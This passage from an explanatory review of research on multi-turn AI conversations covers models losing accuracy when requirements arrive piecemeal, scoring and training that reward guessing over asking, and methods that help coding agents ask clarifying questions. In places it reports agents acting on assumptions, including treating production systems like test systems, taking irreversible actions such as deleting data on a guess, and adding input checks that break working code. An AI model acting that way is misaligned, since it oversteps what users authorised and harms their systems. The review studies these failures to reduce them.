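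These percentages probably overstate the harm from old replies, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. Models' results vary between runs, so some failures would have become successes if rerun with the old replies left in place. The average over all 2,973 conversations is safer evidence because it includes lucky runs as well as unlucky ones.

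Both explanations also have trouble accounting for that average. When every earlier reply is replaced with "Acknowledged", the model has no wrong answer to build on and no reason to read the user's silence as approval of one, yet most of the loss remains. Part of it may come from the placeholder, if the model copied the pattern and wrote a terse final reply. Apart from that, spreading requirements over several messages seems to cause a loss even when the model has assumed nothing.

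Old answers also cause errors in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a data-analysis method, and then asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. The researchers used a language model as a judge and found errors of this kind in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This was almost inevitable, since a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in the conversation, and it doesn't show that the new replies were better. Dropping all earlier replies lowered the quality of GPT-5.2's answers. For most of the models tested, one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked about as well as the full text.

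### Taking silence as approval

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to models misreading the user's intent. They think it is reasonable for a model to answer early, with a provisional answer based on what a typical user would want, because people usually expect a quick answer they can correct rather than a string of questions.

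One explanation is that the trouble starts with the user's next message. The simulated user in a sharded conversation never objects to a wrong assumption and only adds another detail, which the model treats as confirmation. The retrieval study by Handa and Azad offers some support for giving provisional answers, since models in that study answered early in many conversations and lost relatively little performance. The argument for provisional answers is much weaker when the answer is a change to a production database.

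Liu and colleagues split performance into inferring what the user wants and carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every intent I the user might have

P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers intent I from the conversation so far, C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives reply R when it acts on that intent.

Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands and none of the others. If it understands the task in 60% of conversations, it solves 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Solving every task it understands would raise that only to 60%, while understanding the task in 90% of conversations would raise it to 85.5%.

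The formula assumes that once the model knows what the user wants, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its work. This rules out the rival explanation without testing it. Laban and colleagues' recap experiment suggests the assumption is wrong, because restating the whole task didn't fully undo the effect of the earlier conversation.

### Whether larger models can close the gap

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem. Users leave things out, and no model can recover information that isn't there. A larger model only gets better at predicting what the average user wants, which doesn't help with a user who wants something else. As evidence, they point out that large and small models lost about the same share of their scores in the 2025 study. (They describe the loss as about 60%, but that appears to be the share the models kept, since the average loss was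 39%.)

This argument works for the first message of a sharded conversation but not for the last, because by then the user has revealed every piece. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the raw information, and Laban and colleagues' single-list control showed that the pieces are enough to determine the answer.

The model may still be unsure which of its assumptions are correct. Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the different words in a text, and the model writes one that treats "The" and "the" as the same word. The user replies, "It should also skip numbers." They may approve of how the function handles capitals, or they may not have noticed. A larger model couldn't determine which is true either, but it could learn to ask, or not to treat silence as approval.

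Newer results also show that the gap varies by model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 tasks from the 2025 study. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved when the whole task came in one message and when it was spread over several.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
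| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 → 41 | 92 → 64 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash have almost closed the gap on code, but not on the other tasks. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on database queries spread over several messages. The scores may be this similar because the models share one idea of the average user, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or because of something about the test. The set-up matters on mathematics, where GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points in Tack and colleagues' experiment.

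Training has narrowed the gap considerably, though Liu and colleagues also claim that better training alone can't close it. In *MAIGO* (2026), Zheng, Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to reply as it would if its own earlier replies weren't in the conversation. Its accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 52.8% to 66.1%. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 71.7%. The trained models got no extra information during the tests, so the conversations must already have contained enough for them to do better. Misreading could still be the cause, because training on such conversations may also teach a model how the simulated user expresses things.

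### Rewriting the conversation as one instruction

Liu and colleagues' solution is a mediator, a second language model between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one clear instruction, and the assistant works from that. Another model writes a short list of rewriting rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. The researchers used only five tasks of each type to produce these rules and left those tasks out of the test.

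The table shows average scores on code, database queries, tool calls and mathematics.

| Model | Complete instruction | Sharded conversation | With mediator | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

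The largest gains, of 40 to 46 points, were on tool calls. Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler methods with GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised its score only to 54.7, and a memory system that looks up facts from earlier messages raised it to 56.5. The researchers conclude that a model needs to know both the facts and how the user wants to apply them.

However, the mediator's success doesn't show that misreading was the cause. One of the paper's rules is that the mediator must use only what the user said and ignore the assistant's replies, so its rewritten instruction removes the old answers as well as clarifying the request.

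In the experiment with "Acknowledged", deleting the old replies turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures on tasks with right or wrong answers, a net gain of about 6 points across 1,924 conversations. Using the mediator produced a gain of 20 to 24 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and conditions, but it suggests that most of the mediator's benefit comes from putting the requirements together in one place rather than from removing the old replies.

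### When the user says no

Models often stick to their old reasoning even after an explicit correction, which suggests that taking silence for approval is not the main problem. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users who start with a complete problem containing wrong values and then correct them one at a time. The paper also used GPT-4o to trace the causes of wrong final answers in multi-turn conversations, and it attributed 70–90% of them to earlier replies. That is far more than the 15% of the loss that deleting replies recovered, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-4o could identify where a mistake first appeared, but not whether the model would have made it again without the earlier reply.

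*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tests explicit decisions more closely. In one example, the user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. Across the eight models, the average share of tasks solved was:

- 55.4% when the user only revealed details
- 51.0% when the user also asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing
- 49.9% when the user suggested a change and accepted it
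- 47.4% when the user suggested a change and rejected it

Rejected suggestions lowered performance the most, by 8 points, even though they left the task unchanged. The extra discussion alone could account for more than half of that drop, since harmless questions lowered performance by 4.4 points. But the rejected suggestion appeared in about 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection.

Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% even when the task, the suggestion and the rejection were all in a single message. The model had trouble keeping track of which of the user's statements still applied. The drop could not have come from relying on an earlier answer or misreading the user's silence, because there were no earlier turns.

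A misreading can also become a lasting error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records this as "before 6 p.m." Every flight the assistant then offers will be wrong, and if the user turns one down, the rejection shows that something is wrong but not what.

For each flight the user might want, their method, Loci, works out which of the assistant's notes would have to be wrong if that flight were the right one. It then adds up the probabilities of all the flights a note excludes to get the probability that the note is wrong. Loci deletes a note that is very likely wrong, asks the user to confirm a doubtful one, and otherwise carries on. In free-form conversations where the first attempt failed, it needed 46–79% fewer further exchanges than the best alternative. It needs a fixed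 list of possible answers, and the tests assumed that the user's confirmations were reliable.

### Losing code that worked

A correct early answer can also be lost later in the conversation. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models write 542 small Python functions and then make seven changes to each, such as checking inputs, storing earlier results and improving speed. After every change, they reran the original tests, adjusting only how the tests called the code.

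Depending on the model, 40–73% of the functions passed fewer of these tests at the end than at the start. The average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4% for GPT-4o and from 76.1% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. All six models are fairly old, so current ones may do better.

This failure differs from sticking to a wrong assumption, because here the model should have preserved its earlier work. Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures and found that new code conflicted with earlier requirements in 55.7% of them, while the model had lost track of a requirement or its details in only 21.1%. The most common conflict was an input check that rejected valid inputs. Such a check resembles a silent assumption, since the model had to decide for itself which inputs were valid.

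Reminding the model of all earlier requirements before each change helped only a little. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 80.1%, but its first attempts happened to score 3.6 points higher in that run, which accounts for most of the gain. A second method worked better. It reran the tests after each change and, if the result was worse, gave the model the last working version and one more try. This raised DeepSeek-V3 to 87.9% and Llama from 31.6% to 47.3%. The method used the same tests that determined the final score, so a developer whose tests cover less of the program should expect a smaller gain.

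## Why training and product instructions favour acting over asking

Much of the trouble in long conversations starts when a model answers before it has to. Models can ask first, since in *AM-Bench* the same models asked much more often in one scaffold than in the other three. Their usual tendency to answer without asking must therefore come at least partly from how companies train and instruct them.

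### Tests that give no credit for asking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no points. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct result and 0 for everything else, including a reply that asks for clarification. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, including SWE-bench, score this way.

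Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly. The table shows its average score under three sets of rules. In the last row, a user answers the agent's question and the agent then succeeds 80% of the time.

| Rules | Guess | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, nobody answers | 0.3 | 0 |
| A wrong result costs 1 point, nobody answers | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Pass or fail, a user answers | 0.3 | 0.8 |

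Under the first set of rules, guessing is the better choice even if it has only a 1% chance of success. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response to a pass-or-fail test, whatever the model believes about the right answer. This is because some answer always has a chance of earning a point, and declining has none.

They propose penalties like the one in the second row, stated openly in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining scores 0, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

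p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

A penalty of 1 point therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. (The paper also pairs a penalty of 2 with 75%, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.)

The last row shows that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't discourage questions if somebody answers them. *SWE-Clar* scores tasks as passed or failed too, and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better there when it could ask a client. The incentive to guess comes from scoring tasks this way when no user is there to answer.

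Reinforcement learning can turn the incentive into a habit. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the model attempts the incomplete task 20 times, asking in ten and guessing in the other ten. Three guesses pass, so the average score is 3/20, or 0.15.

A common method compares each attempt with that average. The three lucky guesses score 0.85 above it, while the seven wrong guesses and all ten questions score 0.15 below it. These differences add up to +1.5 for guessing (3 × 0.85 − 7 × 0.15) and −1.5 for asking, so the training makes questions rarer. An excellent question also gets the same score as a wrong guess, so the model can't learn to tell good questions from bad ones.

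Experiments with factual questions show that models respond to this kind of reward. Reward schemes usually give no credit for admitting uncertainty, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes one that gives it the same full point as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer before this training. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% in the first test and from 49.4% to 60.9% in the second, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

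In both experiments, the models learned to decline rather than to ask, and saying "I don't know" is much easier than choosing a useful question. Kalai and colleagues also leave incomplete requests out of their formal definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The arithmetic in the table still applies to such requests, because a test gives credit only for the intended result, regardless of why the model was unsure.

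Pass-or-fail training is a plausible cause of commercial models' reluctance to ask questions, but this is hard to confirm because their developers don't publish all the tasks they train on. Such training also doesn't by itself explain some differences between models. On the same office tasks, for example, GPT-5.2 often asked questions and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

### Ratings that may favour a direct answer

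Companies also train chat models on preferences. People, or a language model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. A clarifying question can lose this comparison even if it would have led to a better result, because the benefit comes only after the user answers. (Zhang, Knox and Choi address this by rating a question on the conversation that would follow it.)

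Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* whether preference training makes models do less of the checking that people do in conversation. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. In one lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, a bit like a president or mayor. The teacher asks whether that means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulates the student on the responsibility.

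The researchers distinguish clarifications, which check what the other person meant, from follow-ups, which ask for more information. The table gives the percentage of messages of each type.

| Conversations | Clarifications: people | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| English lessons | 3.8 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
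| Persuasion | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved versions from each stage on the emotional support conversations. The first stage, in which the model learned to imitate example replies, had no clear effect on how well its checking matched people's. In the second stage, preference training, the match got worse as training went on (the correlation was −0.78 for clarifications and −0.70 for follow-ups).

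The match measures whether a model checks at the same points as a person, not how often it checks. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of messages after the first stage to 16.0% after preference training, but clarifications went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training made the model worse at timing its questions than that it stopped the model from asking them.

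The preferences in that experiment came from a language model, so the researchers also examined Llama 7B models that another team had trained on human feedback. Depending on the training method, these models checked 7.0% or 12.1% less often after training, and the match between their checking and people's fell by 39.0% or 42.5%. These averages include acknowledgements such as "I see" as well as questions.

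The training data for Mistral suggests one way training could discourage questions. In that data, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. However, these figures include any question, even a closing offer of more help, and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real chats with OpenAI models, using a language model to label each message. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6% of their messages, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. The abstract describes the models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but those humans were the users. In a separate set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of messages.

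A rate of 2% isn't necessarily too low. The tasks in the two collections differ, which makes comparison difficult, but users seem to have had more trouble with the models. They corrected the assistant or restated their request in about 23% of messages to a model and about 7% of messages to a person. The models also gave users more than they had asked for in 45% of replies, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply that covers several possibilities can sometimes replace a question, though the user then has to find the relevant part.

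The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in these chats. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that needed no question but on only 2% of the rest. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the messages with a model that predicted how each user would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance (AUROC 0.61). For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly calls for clarification, but a model can reasonably answer it by listing the common causes.

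The habit may also begin before preference training. The 2025 paper cites research in which models tended to follow instructions even without being trained to, possibly because the text they first learn from contains so many examples of instructions being carried out. There is good evidence that preference training can worsen the timing of questions in small models from 2023, but its effect on today's coding agents is a reasonable guess.

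### What companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model working as an agent is "expected to fill in details autonomously" while carefully controlling the effects of its actions on the real world. This policy allows an agent to pick numbered pages for the orders page without asking, but not to delete a database on a guess.

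The April 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) was more specific about the danger, giving the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up a desktop and loses every file on it. The model was supposed to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This makes questions part of the intended behaviour but leaves the model to judge when to ask them, which agents often get wrong.

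OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Understanding the user better should improve a model's guesses, but a model that overestimates its understanding will be less likely to ask.

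*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition of the spec with the previous one. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should ask for clarification when needed and check with users who might regret their request on reflection. When a question is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every interpretation, which works in a chat but rarely in code. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. However, users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously applied whatever they said. Mowshowitz regrets this change but also reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

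None of this tells a model never to ask, so OpenAI's published policy can't account for agents that don't ask. The policy also may not be a good guide to behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition. Anthropic has a similar gap between policy and results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. Yet with Claude Code's default settings, Claude Opus 4.7 failed nearly all the HiL-Bench tasks, which require asking questions.

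Product instructions have a clearer effect, because researchers can change them and rerun the same model. When Trinh and colleagues did this on HiL-Bench, instructions that pushed agents to ask greatly improved Codex's results. Product instructions are the best-supported of the proposed causes, but they are only part of the explanation, since the same change helped Claude Code much less.

### The case for carrying on

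The main practical reason for an agent to keep going is that the user may be away. Suppose someone starts a 45-minute job and leaves, and the agent stops after five minutes to ask about the layout of a page. The user returns to find that nothing was done for the last 40 minutes. Guessing lost only 12 minutes on average in the pagination example, so it is the better choice here. Better still, the agent could finish everything that doesn't depend on the layout and leave the question for the user's return.

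Some people do leave agents to work unattended. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of its longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. But the median turn took about 45 seconds, so in most cases the user was probably still nearby, and the argument that an agent shouldn't ask because the user is away is much weaker.

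Guessing also does less harm when mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, who might catch a mistake.

Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many jobs. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). These actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so most coding sessions would contain none and some other sessions would contain several. Some reversible actions also take a lot of work to undo, such as spreading a wrong design across a dozen files.

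Liu and colleagues add that people using chat would often rather get a provisional answer they can correct than a series of questions. All these reasons support guessing when a mistake would do little harm or the user would be slow to reply, but they don't justify treating production systems like test systems, as the agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* did.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

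Anthropic also found that, across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but a task can be complex even when its instructions are complete. Longer jobs also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at random moments would ask more during them too. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It adds that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect the results.

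An agent that asks twice as often may still ask rarely. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns in public projects. Anthropic's rate for complex tasks may well be higher, since Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it on those tasks, and users interrupted it in roughly 5–9% of turns overall. However, the two studies may define requests for clarification differently.

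Claude also classified the reasons why Claude Code stopped work. These were the most common:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of stops were explicitly about an unclear request, though a choice between approaches can also settle something the user left out, such as how the orders page should scroll. Stopping for credentials is different because the agent often can't continue by guessing them.

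Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions probably supplied details that Claude Code could have asked for, but it's unclear how many, because the category also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes. Only 5% of interruptions came from users changing the requirements partway through.

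Companies have a reason to want fewer interruptions, since people buy agents to save themselves work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of times a person stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent may have needed less help, or it may have guessed more often without people noticing. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation.

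## Prompts, tools and scaffolds that make agents ask

Developers can get an agent to ask more without retraining it. Restating the user's messages, or having a mediator rewrite them, only helps with what the user has already said. To get a detail the user left out, the software first has to detect that it is missing, and the methods below differ mainly in how they detect this.

### Comparing several programs

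One early method for code looks for disagreement. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, give the example of a request to "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify the order. The method would handle it like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the request, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. It also writes some test inputs, such as [3, 1, 2], and ordinary software makes many more by changing them slightly.
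3. The software runs every program on the same inputs. Suppose three programs return [1, 2, 3] and one returns [3, 2, 1].
4. Because the outputs differ, the model compares a program from each group and asks whether the order should be ascending or descending.
5. The software adds the user's answer to the request, and the model writes the final program.

If all the outputs match, the software treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs without asking anything.

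Mu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. The method flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. When ten participants answered the questions, the share of problems GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, or roughly one extra problem for every ten questions. The participants could see the tests the programs had to pass, including the expected outputs, so their answers were probably more exact than most users' would be.

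Asking selectively also worked better than asking every time. With simulated users, ClarifyGPT solved 78.7% of the problems, while GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request, solved 73.8%.

The method fails when every program rests on the same assumption. A capable model will probably sort the list in ascending order every time, so a user who wanted descending order would get the wrong program and no question. Programs can also give different results for a clear request because one has a bug, and the user then has to answer a question about a coding error.

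### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, use a separate agent to notice missing information. The main agent explores the project and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows the record of that work and judges whether the instruction lacks something the main agent needs. That judgement is the signal to ask, and the intent agent can revise it as the work reveals more.

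They tested the system on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold.

| Set-up | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No questions | 54.8% |
| One agent, prompted at every turn to check for gaps | 61.2% |
| Two agents | 69.4% |
| One agent, told the issue is incomplete and required to ask first | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

The two agents recovered 91% of the performance lost to missing information, while the single agent that decided for itself when to ask recovered 40%. Some of this advantage could come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

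The compulsory questions did just as well, but every issue in this test was incomplete, so a rule to always ask could hardly go wrong. The intent agent's advantage is that it spares the user some questions. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, gives percentages from the revised paper that show where it asked. They correspond to the following numbers of issues, out of 500:

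| What the two agents did | Issues | Resolved with no questions allowed | Resolved by the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the user | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| Didn't ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

The system usually asked the user nothing about issues that an agent could solve without help, and asked about the ones where answers made a large difference. When it asked, it asked roughly three questions per issue.

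This restraint depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude, the two agents also resolved 69.4% of issues, but they questioned the user on 87% of them and asked more than three times as many questions in total.

The two agents also asked earlier. With Claude, they asked 85% of their questions in the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run. This timing may explain part of the difference in results, since a late answer can mean redoing work.

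### Testing whether an answer would matter

Software can also test a possible question by trying out different answers to it, rather than waiting for programs to produce different outputs. In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model lists many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and the software runs all six on the same inputs.

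In the sorting example, the "ascending" programs return [1, 2, 3] and the "descending" ones return [3, 2, 1], so the software keeps the question. If the question were which sorting algorithm to use, all six programs would return the same list and the software would drop the question. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, which makes it less likely that a single bug will look like an ambiguity. This approach can also catch a gap that ClarifyGPT would miss, because it tries the descending order even if the model would never have chosen it.

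Fang and colleagues compared the methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions per task. The table shows averages for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision, recall and F1 mean the same as in HiL-Bench, but with a list of necessary questions in place of the blockers.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
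| Simple prompt to ask or write code | 42 | 19 | 25 |
| Ask or Assume? | 33 | 24 | 27 |
| ClarifyGPT | 17 | 28 | 20 |
| CONTRA | 45 | 38 | 41 |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions were unnecessary or repeated. The intent agent did only slightly better than the simple prompt, although it had worked well on SWE-bench. The tasks here may have smaller gaps that are harder to spot, such as not saying how to treat an unusual input.

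Even CONTRA missed more than 60% of the necessary questions. With GPT-5.5, it asked 37% of them, compared with 15% for the simple prompt, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or it may have received the right answers and still written faulty code.

The checks also take a lot of computation. Checking ten candidate questions could require writing 60 programs before the user sees the first question. A lighter version checks a question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cut the number of checks by 66–96%. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models, but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method is hard to apply to large tasks, because writing six versions of a whole web page would take much more computation than writing six short functions.

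### Counting the possible values

When an agent calls a tool, it often has to supply values for the tool's arguments. To use a tool for cancelling subscriptions, for example, it must specify which subscription the user means and whether to pause it or end it permanently. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses the list of allowed values for each argument to measure how much the user has left unspecified.

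An argument the user specified gets a certainty of 1. An omitted argument gets 1 divided by the number of values still possible, or a number close to zero if there is no fixed list of values. The certainty of the whole tool call is the product of these figures.

Suppose a user with three subscriptions writes "Cancel my subscription". With three subscriptions and two ways to cancel, there are six possible calls, each with a probability of 1/6. The software compares the possible questions by how much an answer would raise the probability of the best call:

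| Question | Before the answer | After the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subscription? | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pause it or end it permanently? | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The agent asks which subscription first. After the user answers, two calls remain, so the other question is now worth 0.50 instead of 0.17. To avoid repetition, the software subtracts a penalty that grows each time the agent asks about the same argument:

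value of a question = expected gain − λ × number of earlier questions about the same argument

Here λ controls the size of the penalty. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a fixed fraction of the current best call's probability.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on requests in five areas, including document editing, vehicle control and travel. The requests included 213 that were ambiguous, 241 that were complete and 198 that were impossible to carry out as written. On the ambiguous requests, the agent covered 7–39% more of what was required than agents using other methods, which asked 1.5–2.7 times as many questions. The researchers had made many of the ambiguous requests by removing arguments from successful tool calls, and missing arguments are the kind of gap their method counts.

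Because the method counts values, a model's coding errors don't make a request look unclear. But it treats all values as equally likely and all mistakes as equally bad. If the cancellation could also take effect on any of 30 dates, the agent would ask about the date first, even though most people would mind more about losing the wrong subscription. The method also needs a list of arguments, which a request to add pagination to a web page doesn't come with.

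A simpler method is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to score the request from 0 to 1 before every action. A score of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask.

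The model rates its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request, because an agent can know how to delete a file without knowing which file the user meant. The paper's abstract reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. However, an agent that confidently misreads a request will give it a low uncertainty score and carry on. The prompt could also cause over-asking, since it tells the model to be meticulous about any detail left open. In *Ambig-SWE*, strong encouragement to ask led Llama 3.1 to ask questions about nearly every issue that was already fully specified.

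### Question tools and planning modes

Commercial coding agents can also ask the user questions. Claude Code does this with a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's guide to approvals and user input, Claude writes a question, such as which database to use for a new project, and a set of options. The agent pauses while the application shows these to the user and returns their choice. If the user may take a long time to reply, the program can save the session, shut down and resume later.

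A request for permission, such as approval to delete a file, doesn't replace a clarifying question about what the user meant. The user can approve the deletion without noticing that the agent has picked the wrong file.

Spring (2026), which makes software for Java developers, offers its own version of AskUserQuestion that also works with models from OpenAI and Google. Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, but the model writes the options, so they may all rest on the same wrong assumption. For example, a choice between ice hockey and field hockey would be little help to a user looking for hornussen.

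Settings can also prevent an agent from asking questions. According to Anthropic, developers who give Claude Code a custom list of tools must include AskUserQuestion for that tool to work. In some configurations, such as dontAsk mode, Claude Code skips the step that passes requests to the developer's application, so a question may never reach the user. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Silent Guessing Problem* that OpenAI's Codex can't ask when it runs non-interactively, so it has to guess or stop.

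Codex also has a planning mode, in which the agent reads the project, looks for ambiguities and proposes a plan before it writes any code. Reading the project can expose gaps that aren't apparent from the request alone. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, one agent reads the code, questions the developer and reads more code in light of the answers, repeating this until the two agree on what to build. It then writes a specification and checks it for omissions and contradictions before another agent starts work.

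An agent can't find some gaps while planning because they appear only when it writes or runs the code. Some of the product scaffolds that Trinh and colleagues tested discouraged questions at that later stage.

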